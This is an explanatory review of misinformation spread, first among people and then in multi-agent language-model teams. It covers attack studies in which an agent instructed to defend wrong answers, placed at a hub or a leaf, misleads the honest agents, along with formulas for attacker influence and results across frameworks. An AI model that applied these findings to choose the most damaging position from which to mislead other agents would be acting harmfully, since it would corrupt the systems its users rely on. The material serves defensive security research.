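Twitter's data credits every retweet to the original poster. If Ann posts a rumour, Bob retweets it, and 1,000 people retweet it after seeing it on Bob's page, Ann gets credit for 1,001 retweets and Bob for none. The superspreader figures therefore show who first posted the content but leave out the people who relayed it.

DeVerna, Pierri and colleagues (2024), in *Information diffusion assumptions can distort our understanding of social network dynamics*, estimated the missing routes. For each retweet, they drew a likely source at random from the accounts that had already posted the message, favouring those with many followers and those that had posted recently. This method credited influence to many more accounts, including ones that mostly retweeted others. The new ranking correlated with the old one at only 0.19 to 0.33 on Twitter, and at 0.45 to 0.61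 on Bluesky, a similar platform. At one typical setting, the old and new lists of top accounts overlapped by 10% to 33%. The new rankings may be wrong too, because the platforms don't release the true routes.

*Predicting, Evaluating, and Explaining Top Misinformation Spreaders via Archetypal User Behavior* (Verdolotti, Luceri and Giordano, 2026) compared people who write viral posts with "amplifiers", who mainly reshare. One of its scores rewards resharing early. If 100 people reshare a post, the third gets 98 points and the last gets 1. People who wrote viral posts dominated the top of the ranking of misinformation spreaders, while resharing became more common further down. An attacker may need to compromise agents in both roles, just as the web reader in the team of four needs the orchestrator to relay its lie.

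### False news and ordinary users

*The spread of true and false news online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018) seems to contradict the studies of supersharers. It traced about 126,000 cascades (chains of retweets with a single origin) that spread stories checked by six fact-checking organisations between 2006 and 2017. True stories rarely reached more than 1,000 people, while the top 1% of false cascades reached between 1,000 and 100,000. True stories took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people.

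People who spread false stories had fewer followers than those who spread true ones, followed fewer accounts, tweeted less and were less often verified, so their connections did not explain why false stories spread further. Vosoughi and colleagues found that false stories were still 70% more likely to be retweeted after controlling for these traits of the original poster. They suggested that novelty was one reason, because the false stories differed more from what users had recently seen.

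Both sets of findings can be true, because a few accounts can produce most of the volume while the typical person in a false cascade is ordinary. The study compared people who spread false stories with people who spread true ones, and the two groups had heavily overlapping follower counts and activity levels. The cumulative distributions were never more than about ten percentage points apart for follower counts, or about five for activity. This comparison also doesn't show which members of a false cascade carried it furthest.

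The speed and reach of false news may also depend on the setting. Grinberg and colleagues found that people who saw a political link matching their views were about as likely to share it from a fake-news site as from any other site. *The Role of Influencers and Echo Chambers* reports that on a Taiwanese forum, vaccine misinformation averaged 2.33 reposts and true information 2.39. Vosoughi and colleagues also had to infer who retweeted from whom, partly from lists of followers. When DeVerna, Pierri and colleagues rebuilt over 40,000 of these retweet cascades under other assumptions, the links inside the larger ones changed almost completely, as did measures such as depth, though not necessarily by as much. The number of people in a cascade doesn't depend on these assumptions.

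### When do influential people start large cascades?

Watts and Dodds (2007), in *Influentials, Networks, and Public Opinion Formation*, used simulations of 10,000 people to test marketers' long-held assumption that a small group of influential people drives changes in public opinion. Each simulated person adopted a new opinion once a certain share of their contacts had, 18% on average. Watts and Dodds compared cascades of adoption that started from one of the best-connected 10%, the "influentials", with those that started from an average person.

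The network's density mattered far more than who started the cascade. In very sparse networks, cascades died out because people had too few contacts. In very dense ones, most people needed several contacts to adopt first, so one starter couldn't spread a cascade far. At densities in between, almost anyone could start a cascade that covered much of the network. These cascades depended on a critical mass of easily influenced people, who adopt after a single contact does. At a threshold of 18%, these are people with five contacts or fewer.

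To judge whether influentials were worth the attention, Watts and Dodds divided their advantage in cascade size by their advantage in direct contacts:

$$\text{relative multiplier}=\frac{\text{cascade from an influential}\,/\,\text{cascade from an average person}}{\text{contacts of an influential}\,/\,\text{contacts of an average person}}$$

When people had three contacts on average, influentials had about six, but their cascades were barely larger than anyone else's, so the relative multiplier was only about one-half. It rose above 1 only in a narrow band of densities, near the upper end of the range where large cascades were possible.

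The researchers then made the number of contacts per person much more unequal, so that the most influential person reached 119 others directly instead of 12. At the lower edge of the range, influentials now triggered cascades more than ten times as large as average with about six times as many contacts, or roughly 1.7 times as large per contact. But cascades in these networks were smaller on average, because the easily influenced people had fewer contacts to pass the opinion on to. In some networks made up of close-knit groups, influentials triggered smaller cascades than average people did, because their contacts were mostly other influentials, who were hard to persuade.

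The results did not depend entirely on thresholds. When each contact had an independent chance of passing the opinion on, influentials still started somewhat larger cascades, but the relative multiplier stayed below 1.

These simulations compare the average influential person with the average person, while an attacker wants the single best starting point or the best set, which is the problem of influence maximization. Watts and Dodds also left out broadcasters and celebrities, and doubted that anyone personally influences more than 100 others. A Twitter account with a million followers, or an orchestrator that instructs 100 workers, has the kind of reach they considered unrealistic for personal influence.

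### Experiments that chose the starting people

Field experiments can separate the effect of position from the habits of well-connected people, because the researchers decide who receives the information first. Banerjee, Chandrasekhar, Duflo and Jackson (2019) ran two in India for *Using Gossips to Spread Information*. They asked villagers to name people who would be good at spreading news, so they didn't have to map the network. In each of 213 villages, they told a few people about a free raffle that anyone could enter by phone. Villages produced 8.1 calls on average when those people were chosen at random, 6.9 when they were respected elders, and 11.7 when they were the nominated "gossips".

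The second experiment spread information about vaccination camps in 521 villages. About 22% more children received vaccinations each month when the nominated gossips got the information than when randomly chosen people did. Data from other villages showed that people nominated this way tend to be central in the network, and not just because they have many friends. In the raffle, elders did no better than random villagers, so high standing was not enough.

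The Malawian trial by Beaman and colleagues used a tougher comparison group. The researchers trained two farmers per village in a new planting technique. In the comparison villages, a government extension worker chose the farmers as usual. In the others, the researchers chose them using models of how information spreads through the village's network, or by where people lived. Choices based on the network models could outperform the extension workers' choices, which suggests that network position adds something to local judgement.

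These experiments provide the best evidence that information travels further among people when it starts with well-chosen individuals. But the information was true and useful, and the people who helped spread it had no reason to mislead anyone. People may be more resistant to a falsehood, and someone who repeatedly spreads falsehoods may lose the trust that made them a good starting point.

### From people to AI agents

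Activity will matter in agent systems only where agents can post as much as they like. In the team of four, the orchestrator decides who acts next, so a compromised reviewer can't flood the others with messages. An agent on an open platform like Moltbook, or in a team with a shared message board, may be able to. Limits on posting could help there. In a simulation by Grinberg and colleagues, a cap of 20 political links per person per day removed 32% of the content from fake-news sites and affected only 1% of the content posted by people who weren't supersharers.

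Connections and credibility may be more closely linked among agents than among people. Twitter users choose whom to follow and can ignore anyone, and people who follow supersharers may already have wanted what those accounts shared. In an agent team, the owner configures who reads whose messages, and workers usually have instructions to do what the orchestrator asks, so the orchestrator has authority as well as connections. A leaf with a trusted job, such as the reviewer, may also have authority despite having few connections.

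The "critical mass" result suggests that defenders should ask which agents are easily persuaded, as well as which are well connected. In a system that mixes strong and weak models, a falsehood might spread through the weak ones. If every agent is a copy of one model, there may be no group that is easier to persuade than the rest, since copies tend to respond alike.

Researchers sometimes use language models to simulate people in studies of misinformation, and Choi and colleagues show why the results may mislead. They used three surveys, two of Americans (486 and 377 people) and one of 708 South Koreans. They gave several models a profile of each participant, including demographic details, attitudes and the people they talked to. The models then answered as that participant, rating how accurate each false claim was and how willing they would be to share it.

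| | Real participants | Simulated participants |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between belief and sharing | 0.34–0.61 | 0.74–0.96 |
| Variation in answers that the profile explains | 4–23% | 58–87% |
| Effect of removing network information | Predictions get worse | Little or no effect |

The simulated people were far more likely than real people to share only what they believed. Their answers followed from attitudes such as trust in science, and the people around them had almost no influence. Rewording the profiles or changing their order made little difference. Such a simulated population could understate how much a person's position in a network affects what they believe and share.

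The models in this study read a description of someone's contacts but received no messages from them, so we can't conclude that agents ignore their neighbours. In the simulations by Passaro and colleagues, where agents did interact, the network's shape mattered a great deal.

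## How much more can a compromised hub sway a team than a compromised leaf?

In the basic cascade models above, an agent either holds the false idea or doesn't, and once it adopts the idea, it never gives it up. But agents that discuss a question can also grow more or less confident and change their minds several times. In *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026) used a model with degrees of belief to work out how far one attacker can pull a team, then tested its predictions on teams of language models. In these tests, an attacker at the hub of a star corrupted honest agents nearly three times as often as an attacker at a leaf.

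### How an agent's belief changes

The model comes from *Social influence and opinions* (Friedkin and Johnsen, 1990), a paper in mathematical sociology. In an earlier model by Morris DeGroot, people repeatedly average their opinions with those of others, which explains how a group comes to agree. In Friedkin and Johnsen's model, each person also keeps a lasting attachment to their initial opinion. *Opinion evolution in time-varying social influence networks with prejudiced agents* (2017) explains that this attachment can prevent agreement.

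Abedini and colleagues represent agent $i$'s belief after round $t$, $b_i(t)$, as a list of probabilities, one for each possible answer. In every round, the agent mixes three ingredients:

$$b_i(t+1)=\gamma_i\,s_i+(1-\gamma_i)\alpha_i\,b_i(t)+(1-\gamma_i)(1-\alpha_i)\sum_j w_{ij}\,b_j(t)$$

The first ingredient is the agent's prior belief $s_i$, which comes from its training and instructions. Its weight, $\gamma_i$, is the agent's stubbornness. The second is the agent's current belief, and $\alpha_i$ (peer resistance) sets how firmly the agent holds it. The third is an average of its neighbours' beliefs, weighted by $w_{ij}$, the attention agent $i$ gives to neighbour $j$. Each agent's attention weights add up to 1.

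Suppose an agent puts a quarter of the weight on its prior, half on its current belief and a quarter on its neighbours. It starts out certain that the answer is A, and its only neighbour always insists on B. The agent gives B a probability of 0.25 after one round, 0.375 after two and about 0.44 after three, and it never gets past 0.5. The weight on the current belief slows the change, but the final belief depends only on the balance between the other two weights. Peer pull, $\psi$, measures that balance. It is the weight on neighbours divided by the combined weight on neighbours and prior:

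$$\psi=\frac{(1-\gamma)(1-\alpha)}{\gamma+(1-\gamma)(1-\alpha)}$$

In this example $\psi=0.5$, so the agent ends up halfway between its own prior and its neighbour's view.

### One agent that never changes its mind

If no agent is stubborn, a connected team normally reaches a consensus, and the hub of a star already has an advantage. When all the agents have the same peer resistance, the hub's opening view carries half the weight in the consensus and the leaves split the other half equally. In a star of six agents, the hub therefore counts five times as much as any one leaf, whether its opening view is a lie or an honest mistake.

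Now suppose that one agent, the attacker, never changes its view. The honest agents keep moving towards their neighbours' views, so each round the attacker pulls any agreement they reach a little closer to its own view. The process settles only once everyone agrees with the attacker. In the model, this happens wherever the attacker is in the network and however little attention it gets, as long as it gets some.

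But the attacker's position determines how long the takeover takes. Suppose six agents discuss a question, and the five honest ones have no stubbornness but start out certain that the attacker is wrong. In each round, every honest agent puts three-quarters of the weight on its current belief and splits the other quarter equally among its neighbours' beliefs. After ten rounds, the honest agents' average belief in the attacker's answer is 0.94 if the attacker is the hub of a star, 0.40 if the team is a complete network and 0.21 if the attacker is a leaf of a star. All three figures would eventually reach 1, but a real discussion may end long before that.

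A little stubbornness changes the outcome, because each honest agent's prior pulls it back equally strongly in every round. The team then settles on a mixture of the attacker's view and the honest agents' priors. An agent with only peer resistance clings to its current belief, which slows the shift but doesn't prevent it. Without stubbornness, $\psi$ equals 1 for any agent that listens to its neighbours at all, so the agent eventually adopts the attacker's view completely.

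Abedini and colleagues acknowledge that stubbornness also makes it harder for the team to agree on the right answer. An honest agent whose prior is wrong will hold on to part of its mistake when other agents correct it.

### The attacker's share

To compare positions, Abedini and colleagues average the final opinions of all $N$ agents, including the attacker. This average is a weighted mixture of everyone's prior beliefs, and the attacker's weight in it, $r$, is its share of the group opinion. The formulas assume that the attacker is wholly stubborn, that all the honest agents have the same peer pull $\psi$, and that every honest agent choosing between the attacker and other neighbours gives the attacker the same attention weight $w$:

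$$r_{\text{hub}}=\frac1N+\frac{N-1}{N}\,\psi$$

$$r_{\text{complete}}=\frac1N+\frac{w(N-1)\psi}{N\,[1-\psi(1-w)]}$$

$$r_{\text{leaf}}=\frac1N+\frac{w\psi\,[1+(N-2)\psi]}{N\,[1-\psi^2(1-w)]}$$

The $1/N$ in each formula is the attacker's own opinion, which counts the same as any other agent's. The other term measures how far the attacker has moved the honest agents' opinions.

The hub's formula has no $w$ because the hub is a leaf's only neighbour and so receives all the attention the leaf gives to other agents. A compromised hub also stops passing on the honest leaves' opinions, so each of them receives only the hub's message.

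In a complete network, the attacker competes with every honest agent for attention. A compromised leaf in a star network must first persuade the hub. The hub weighs the leaf's claim against its own prior and the other leaves' views, and those leaves then weigh the hub's view against their own priors, so the claim weakens at both steps.

With six agents, a peer pull of 0.5 and equal attention to each of five neighbours ($w=0.2$), the shares are:

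$$r_{\text{hub}}=\tfrac16+\tfrac56(0.5)\approx0.58$$

$$r_{\text{complete}}=\tfrac16+\frac{0.2\times5\times0.5}{6\times0.6}\approx0.31$$

$$r_{\text{leaf}}=\tfrac16+\frac{0.2\times0.5\times3}{6\times0.8}\approx0.23$$

The hub's share of the group opinion is about 2.5 times the leaf's. This understates the difference in influence because both shares include the attacker's own opinion, which makes up a sixth of the group opinion in any position. The third column of the table below excludes it and shows the attacker's average weight in honest agents' opinions. By that measure, the hub has nearly seven times the leaf's influence.

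| Attacker's position | Share of the group opinion | Average weight in honest agents' opinions | Peer pull needed for a majority share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub of a star | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Member of a complete network | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.77 |
| Leaf of a star | 0.23 | 0.08 | 0.87 |

The last column shows how easily led the honest agents must be for the attacker's share to exceed one half, still with six agents and equal attention. A hub's share can exceed one half even when the honest agents trust their own priors more than their neighbours, but a leaf's can do so only if they almost ignore their priors.

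Abedini and colleagues prove that the order is the same for any team of three or more agents and any peer pull and attention weight between 0 and 1. The proof assumes the attacker has the same attention weight whether it is a leaf or a member of a complete network. In practice those weights may differ, since a persuasive leaf might hold most of the hub's attention. If it holds 80%, its share in the six-agent example rises to 0.38, above the attacker's 0.31 in the complete network. Even with all of the hub's attention, the leaf's share reaches only 0.42.

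As a defense, the researchers tried using trust scores to tell agents to pay less attention to a suspect. According to the formulas, this weakens an attacker in a complete network or at a leaf, but not at a hub, because the leaves have no other agent to listen to.

### What happens as the team grows?

With equal attention and a peer pull of 0.5, the shares change with team size as follows:

| Agents | Hub | Member of a complete network | Leaf |
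|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.35 |
| 6 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| 8 | 0.56 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 0.51 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

As honest agents join the team, the attacker's share falls towards zero in a complete network or at a leaf, because each new agent takes some of the attention. A compromised hub's share falls only to $\psi$, and only because its own opinion becomes a smaller part of the average. Its weight in each honest agent's opinion stays at 0.5, whether it has three leaves or 99. In this model, adding workers to a team with a compromised orchestrator gives a company more misled agents without reducing the attacker's influence on any of them.

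Adding agents also protects a complete network less if the attacker can keep a fixed fraction of everyone's attention, for instance by arguing more forcefully than the rest. If it keeps 20%, its share of influence in a very large team levels off at about 0.17 in a complete network and 0.06 at a leaf.

### Testing the prediction

Abedini and colleagues tested these predictions on teams of six agents, with one attacker in each team. They used six models, all from 2025 or early 2026, and 200 multiple-choice questions. Half the questions came from CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, and half from ToolBench, where the agents had to pick the right software tool for a user's request from a list of five names.

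Each agent first answered alone, giving a probability for every option. Then, for ten rounds, the agents read their neighbours' answers and reasoning and revised their own beliefs. The attacker was instructed to defend a randomly chosen wrong answer and to be highly persuasive and hard to persuade. The researchers also used instructions to vary how agreeable and persuasive the honest agents were.

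The attack success rate is the share of honest agents that started with the right answer and finished with a wrong one. It covers only questions that all the honest agents got right by the end of a discussion without an attacker. Averaged over all models and conditions, the rate was 0.65 with the attacker at the hub, 0.33 in a complete network and 0.24 with the attacker at a leaf. With no attacker, it ranged from 0 to 0.14 depending on the model and question set, so probably only a few of the switches would have happened anyway.

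The results differ widely between models, which the averages don't show. The table averages each model's results over both question sets and all versions of the honest agents' instructions.

| Model | Hub | Complete network | Leaf | Hub ÷ leaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.65 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 13.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.58 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 7.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.68 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 3.9 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.13 | 2.6 |
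| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.43 | 2.0 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 1.4 |

All six models follow the predicted order, but the hub's advantage over a leaf ranges from 1.4 times to nearly 14 times. The two OpenAI models at the top of the table resisted the attacker well unless it was the hub. In a complete network, every honest agent can see four honest colleagues who disagree with the attacker, which may help these models resist. Ministral, the smallest model, often gave way wherever the attacker was placed, so keeping the attacker out of the hub would do little to protect a team built on a model like it.

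One discussion among Gemini agents shows that a compromised leaf can still sway the whole team. The task was to choose a tool for sending a text message, and all five honest agents started with the correct one, SMS_v2. The compromised leaf argued for a tool called petFood. The hub switched to petFood after one round. The four honest leaves could hear only the hub, so they then heard only the false answer, and they switched after the second round. All five honest agents still preferred petFood after the tenth.

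How agreeable the honest agents were instructed to be also mattered, though sometimes in the opposite direction to the model's prediction. More agreeable agents have a higher peer pull, so the attacker should do better against them in every position. On average it did, and with GPT-OSS-120B the attack success rate at the hub was 0.95 against very agreeable agents and 0.21 against moderately agreeable ones. But in a complete network the rates were 0.05 and 0.14, respectively, and GPT-5 mini showed the same reversal in complete networks. This may be because very agreeable agents also agree with their honest colleagues, who outnumber the attacker. If so, agreeableness would mainly be dangerous when agents hear only from the attacker.

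The researchers also varied the team size from four to eight agents, using five of the models. Larger teams generally resisted better. The improvement was clearest in complete networks and when the attacker was at a leaf. When the attacker was at the hub, the improvement was too small to cancel the hub's advantage. These results fit the formulas reasonably well, which predict that going from four agents to eight halves the attacker's weight in honest agents' opinions in a complete network, cuts it by more than half at a leaf, and leaves it unchanged at the hub.

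### Do language models really behave this way?

The researchers fitted the Friedkin-Johnsen equation to the agents' reported beliefs after the experiments; the agents did not use it themselves. They measured the fit with $R^2$, the share of the variation in beliefs that the equation accounts for. Depending on the language model and question set, $R^2$ ranged from 0.851 to 0.982 when they fitted all ten rounds, and from 0.766 to 0.968 when they fitted the first seven and predicted the last three. Ministral had the worst fit in both cases.

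Two features of the experiment make a good fit easier to achieve. First, the honest agents' instructions specified roughly how far to shift their beliefs. Very agreeable agents were to move 70–80% when a colleague gave any reasoning, and moderately agreeable ones 30–40% when a colleague exposed a real flaw. The equation also describes agents shifting part of the way towards a neighbour, so the instructions may have produced some of the behaviour the model fits. Second, beliefs usually settled before the tenth round, and the last few rounds are easier to predict when little changes in them.

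*Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (Pokharel and Dantu, 2026) avoids the second problem by scoring only the changes from one round to the next. In its experiments, three agents arranged in a ring, with no attacker, discussed medical diagnoses for five rounds. The Friedkin-Johnsen model explained 30–37% of the variation in those changes when fitted to a discussion, but only 4–12% when fitted to some discussions of a case and used to predict another. These results don't directly contradict those of Abedini and colleagues, because the language models and task were different, but they suggest that the very high $R^2$ figures overstate how well the equation predicts an agent's next move.

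They also found that agents sometimes became more confident than the standard model allows. If agents only average their starting opinions, none can become more confident than the most confident agent was at the start. Yet in 77% of the discussions among Llama-3.1-70B agents, an agent's belief in the correct diagnosis rose more than 0.10 above that limit, in one case from 0.60 to 0.93. Two other language models exceeded the limit by that much in only about a quarter of discussions, and the standard model described one of them, gpt-oss-20b, better than a more complex alternative did. In *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026), most of the language models again followed the Friedkin-Johnsen pattern, and Mistral Large fitted it worst.

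One explanation for the discrepancies is that agents drift towards an opinion built into the language model, whatever view they started with. Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, had 20 agents debate topics such as Bitcoin and veganism for 80 rounds. DeGroot's model predicts that the group will settle on an average of the starting opinions, with central agents counting for more. It correctly predicted whether agents would end up for, neutral or against 32% of the time, about as often as guessing would. Agents that began mostly in favour of Bitcoin could still turn against it, while on veganism the bias was in favour. DeGroot's model did predict how quickly the agents would agree.

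*Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (Probine, Bayiz et al., 2026) found something similar among 30 agents discussing climate change, vaccines and gun control. Accounting for agents' attachment to their starting opinions barely improved predictions, but accounting for a pull towards a built-in opinion cut the error in the predicted average opinion by up to 88%. Neighbours had almost no influence on Llama 3.1 agents on any of the three topics, but they influenced Gemma 3 agents discussing gun control more than the built-in opinion did.

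Neither study included an attacker that refused to change its mind, so they don't show that a compromised hub is harmless, but they do suggest that its advantage depends on the subject. If every agent is a copy of a model with a firm view, a hub that argues against that view has to overcome the same resistance in each leaf. A lie that matches the built-in view might spread from any position. Abedini and colleagues allow the prior belief $s_i$ to include biases from training, so their equation can represent a built-in view, but their formulas for the attacker's share don't predict which lies will meet resistance.

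### From opinion share to attack success

The predicted shares for six agents (0.58, 0.31 and 0.23) are close to the measured success rates (0.65, 0.33 and 0.24) only by coincidence. The predictions use a peer pull of 0.5, chosen for illustration, and another value would give different shares. The two quantities also differ, since a share is the attacker's weight in an average of beliefs that includes its own, while attack success counts honest agents whose final answer is wrong.

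A small change in belief can make a large difference to the answers. Suppose that all the honest agents start out certain of the right answer and give it up when the attacker's answer becomes more probable. Attack success is then 0 if the attacker's weight in their opinions is 0.49, and 1 if it is 0.51, because all the agents switch at the same point. Real agents differ in how certain they are, which smooths out the jump, but we still can't use the formulas to calculate how many answers will change. The formulas do predict which position is most damaging to compromise, and on average the experiments confirm that prediction.

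The tests also cover only small teams, and the results for 100 agents come from the formulas alone. The multiple-choice questions had known answers and every agent saw the same question, so an honest agent could check the attacker's claim against its own reasoning, even when the attacker was the only other agent it heard from.

Agents in working systems often lack that protection, because they have different jobs and different information. *MESA* (Li, Domico and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes channels that carry information available nowhere else from channels that repeat what the receiver could learn from another source. In the team of four, only the web reader has seen the supplier's documentation. If it lies about the contents, the orchestrator has almost no prior belief to weigh against the lie, and the coder and the reviewer can't correct it. In the model's terms, the orchestrator's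 peer pull on that question is close to 1, and the web reader gets nearly all of the orchestrator's attention. The orchestrator then repeats the lie to the others, which gives the web reader much of a hub's influence even though it is a leaf.

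## Are hierarchies safer or more fragile than flat teams?

A hub can stop a worker's error from reaching the user, but it can also mislead the whole team if it is compromised. Two studies seem to disagree about whether a team should have one. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, found that a faulty agent hurt hierarchies least, reducing their performance by 5.5% on average, compared with 10.5% for flat teams and 23.7% for chains. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *NetSafe*, found that a star held up worst of five topologies and a chain held up best. One attacker cut the accuracy of the star's honest agents on factual questions from 95.03% to 66.80%.

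Most of the conflict over hubs disappears once we ask which agent the researchers corrupted.

### A faulty worker under an honest judge

Huang and colleagues tested two existing chains, two flat teams and two hierarchies, using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. In the chains, each agent passes its work to the next. In the flat teams, agents exchange messages as equals. In the hierarchies, lower-level agents work on a problem and an agent above them settles the answer. The tasks were writing short Python programs, solving arithmetic puzzles with hidden traps, translating ambiguous sentences and judging which of two chatbot replies was better.

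The researchers corrupted one agent at a time. They either rewrote its instructions so that it kept doing its job but added mistakes that were hard to notice, or left the agent unchanged and altered a fifth of the lines or sentences in each message it sent.

| System | Structure | Corrupted agent | Agent that gives the final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | Chain | Code engineer | Test engineer |
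| Self-collaboration | Chain | Coder | Tester |
| CAMEL (two agents) | Flat | Assistant | User |
| SPP | Flat | Programmer | AI assistant |
| MAD | Hierarchy | Debater | Judge |
| AgentVerse | Hierarchy | Solver | Critic |

In both hierarchies, the corrupted agent was a worker and the agent with the final say stayed honest. Huang and colleagues think hierarchies did well because the top agent saw several answers to the same problem and could reject a bad one. The orchestrator in the team of four doesn't have that advantage, because it receives only one version of the script, from its only coder, and has nothing to compare it with.

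Huang and colleagues found that corrupting more senior agents did more harm, but they tested this only on programming problems and only in CAMEL and MetaGPT, which they don't class as hierarchies. CAMEL solved 25.3% of the problems when the agent that gives instructions was faulty and 29.3% when the assistant that follows them was faulty. MetaGPT solved 22.0% with a faulty product manager and 26.8% with a faulty coder.

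The size of the hierarchies' advantage is uncertain. *On the Resilience of Multi-Agent Systems with Malicious Agents* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, reported drops of 23.6% for hierarchies and 46.4% and 49.8% for the other two structures. The later averages also come from different mixes of tasks. Both hierarchies did all four tasks, while one of the two chain systems and one of the two flat ones did only programming, where faulty agents did the most harm. In MAD, the debate system, added errors sometimes improved the results, perhaps because an obvious mistake prompted a second check or moved a repetitive debate forward.

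Some of the chains' weakness came from agents that accepted whatever they received. Self-collaboration solved 76.2% of the programming problems normally and 43.3% when its coder had corrupted instructions. Telling every agent to challenge the work it received raised the score to 70.7% without changing the topology.

### An attacker at the centre of a star

Yu and colleagues had six copies of GPT-4o-mini answer the same questions. Over ten rounds, the agents read their neighbours' answers and reasoning and revised their own. One agent had instructions to argue for wrong answers. The set contained 153 true-or-false factual questions, 127 commonsense questions and 113 arithmetic word problems. Huang and colleagues scored the team's final answer, but in this setup no agent answered for the team, so Yu and colleagues averaged the accuracy of the five honest agents.

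The attacker was always agent 1, and the paper's centrality scores show that this agent was at the centre of the star, the root of the tree and the end of the chain. Comparing the star with the chain therefore changes the attacker's position as well as the topology. The scores also imply that the star's outer agents formed a ring, so each received messages from two honest neighbours as well as from the attacker. A compromised hub might do even more harm in an ordinary star, which lacks those links.

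Yu and colleagues proposed a measure called attack path vulnerability, the number of shortest routes that an attacker starts or relays, divided by the number of ordered pairs of agents:

$$\mathrm{APV}=\frac{\text{shortest routes that an attacker starts or relays}}{n(n-1)}$$

The team of four has 12 ordered pairs. A compromised orchestrator starts three routes and relays the six between its workers, which gives 9/12, or 0.75. A compromised coder starts three routes and relays none, which gives 0.25. If there is one attacker and only one shortest route between any two agents, the measure is a rescaled version of the betweenness $b$ defined earlier:

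$$\mathrm{APV}=\frac1n+\frac{2b}{n(n-1)}$$

The table compares this measure with the results on factual questions. The average distances follow from the positions of the attackers.

| Topology | Attacker's position | APV | Average steps from attacker to honest agents | Honest agents' accuracy, first to tenth round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | End | 0.17 | 3.0 | 93.5% to 84.2% |
| Complete | All positions alike | 0.17 | 1.0 | 94.1% to 80.4% |
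| Cycle (a closed ring) | All positions alike | 0.40 | 1.8 | 93.9% to 78.2% |
| Tree | Root | 0.57 | 1.6 | 93.9% to 75.0% |
| Star with outer ring | Centre | 0.50 | 1.0 | 95.0% to 66.8% |

Accuracy mostly fell further where the attacker was on more of the shortest routes. The chain may have done well because the attacker was at the end. In third place, the attacker would have an APV of 0.57, the same as at the root of the tree. Yu and colleagues calculated the correlation between the rankings by APV and by final accuracy, on a scale where identical rankings score 1 and unrelated ones average 0. The correlation was 0.70 for facts, 0.30 for arithmetic and 0.10 for commonsense questions. With only five networks, these results are weak evidence that APV predicts damage.

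Distance from the attacker seems to offer some protection. In the preprint of *NetSafe*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) concluded that networks are safer when agents are further from the attacker on average. (Their discussion states this backwards, and the published version omits the claim.) They noted that the agent at the far end of the chain was about ten percentage points more accurate than its counterpart in the cycle, which was next to the attacker. But distance can't be the whole explanation. In the complete network, every honest agent was one step from the attacker but also heard from four other honest agents, and accuracy stayed higher than in the cycle or the tree.

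The attacker's position mattered much less when agents could work out the answer or had been trained against the content. On arithmetic, the star lost only about two points of accuracy, and the complete network finished with the highest accuracy. When the attacker defended social stereotypes, the honest agents recognised them as biased almost every time in all five topologies. In another test, the researchers bypassed the safety training of five agents in a complete network, and the sixth still produced almost no harmful content.

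On factual questions, the attacker often abandoned its wrong answers. Its accuracy rose sharply in the second round and then settled near 50%, so an attacker that always kept its wrong answers might have done more damage. Adding honest agents did not reliably help the star. When Yu and colleagues raised the number of honest agents from seven to nine, the star's accuracy fell from 74.9% to 71.1%.

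### The same team with a corrupted hub or leaf

Huang and colleagues did not test an attacker at the top of a hierarchy, and Yu and colleagues did not test one at the edge of a star, so neither study fairly compares the two positions. Abedini and colleagues tested both in the same team and found that an attacker at the hub misled nearly three times as many honest agents as one at a leaf.

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, found a larger gap in working software. They set up two frameworks, CrewAI and LangGraph, as stars and introduced a false claim through either the manager or a worker. They then counted the agents that repeated or relied on the claim, excluding those that mentioned it only to reject it.

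| Framework | Infection rate from the hub | Infection rate from a leaf |
|---|---|---|
| CrewAI | 100% | 15.9% |
| LangGraph | 100% | 9.7% |

A hierarchy's robustness depends on where the error starts. An uncompromised manager blocked most of what came from a compromised worker, but when the manager itself was compromised, the error spread to every other agent.

Xie and colleagues explain the difference with a version of the cascade model in which agents can recover. In each round, an agent that holds the error passes it to each reader with probability $\beta$ and drops it with probability $\delta$. While few agents hold the error, it tends to grow if

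$$\beta\,\rho(A)>\delta$$

Here $\rho(A)$ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix that records which agents read which. For four agents with two-way links, it is about 1.6 in a chain, 1.7 in a star and 3 in a complete network, so a complete network amplifies errors most readily. In a star of $n$ agents, an error that starts at the hub contributes $\sqrt{n-1}$ times as much to this early growth as one that starts at a leaf. For a team of ten, that is a factor of three, well below the measured ratios of 6.3 and 10.3. One reason may be that the formula treats a manager's instructions and a worker's reports as equally persuasive.

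Flat teams were also vulnerable. Xie and colleagues planted a plausible but outdated notice about a data source in the first agent of each of six frameworks. In five of them, every agent adopted the error, even though some of the teams had reviewers. It spread one agent at a time in chains, reached all the workers at once in stars, and spread almost immediately where every agent could read all the others' messages. When the researchers fitted their model to the different topologies, the recovery rate $\delta$ was at most 2.5% per round. With so little recovery, the condition for growth is easy to meet, and the topology mainly affects how fast an error spreads.

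The software also matters. In another test with more persuasive false claims, CrewAI was the most resistant of the six frameworks. Its final result was corrupted in 32–52% of runs, depending on the task and the wording, compared with at least 98% for LangGraph, the other framework with a star layout.

### When an honest hub is wrong

An honest supervisor protects a team only if the supervisor's own judgement is good. In *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, Han, Tan and colleagues (2026) gave teams of seven agents, none controlled by an attacker, 448 claims that the fact-checking website Snopes had reviewed in early 2025. In the star-shaped teams, six agents sent their verdicts to a hub agent, which decided in a single round. In the flat teams, agents compared verdicts with two to six neighbours for up to ten rounds.

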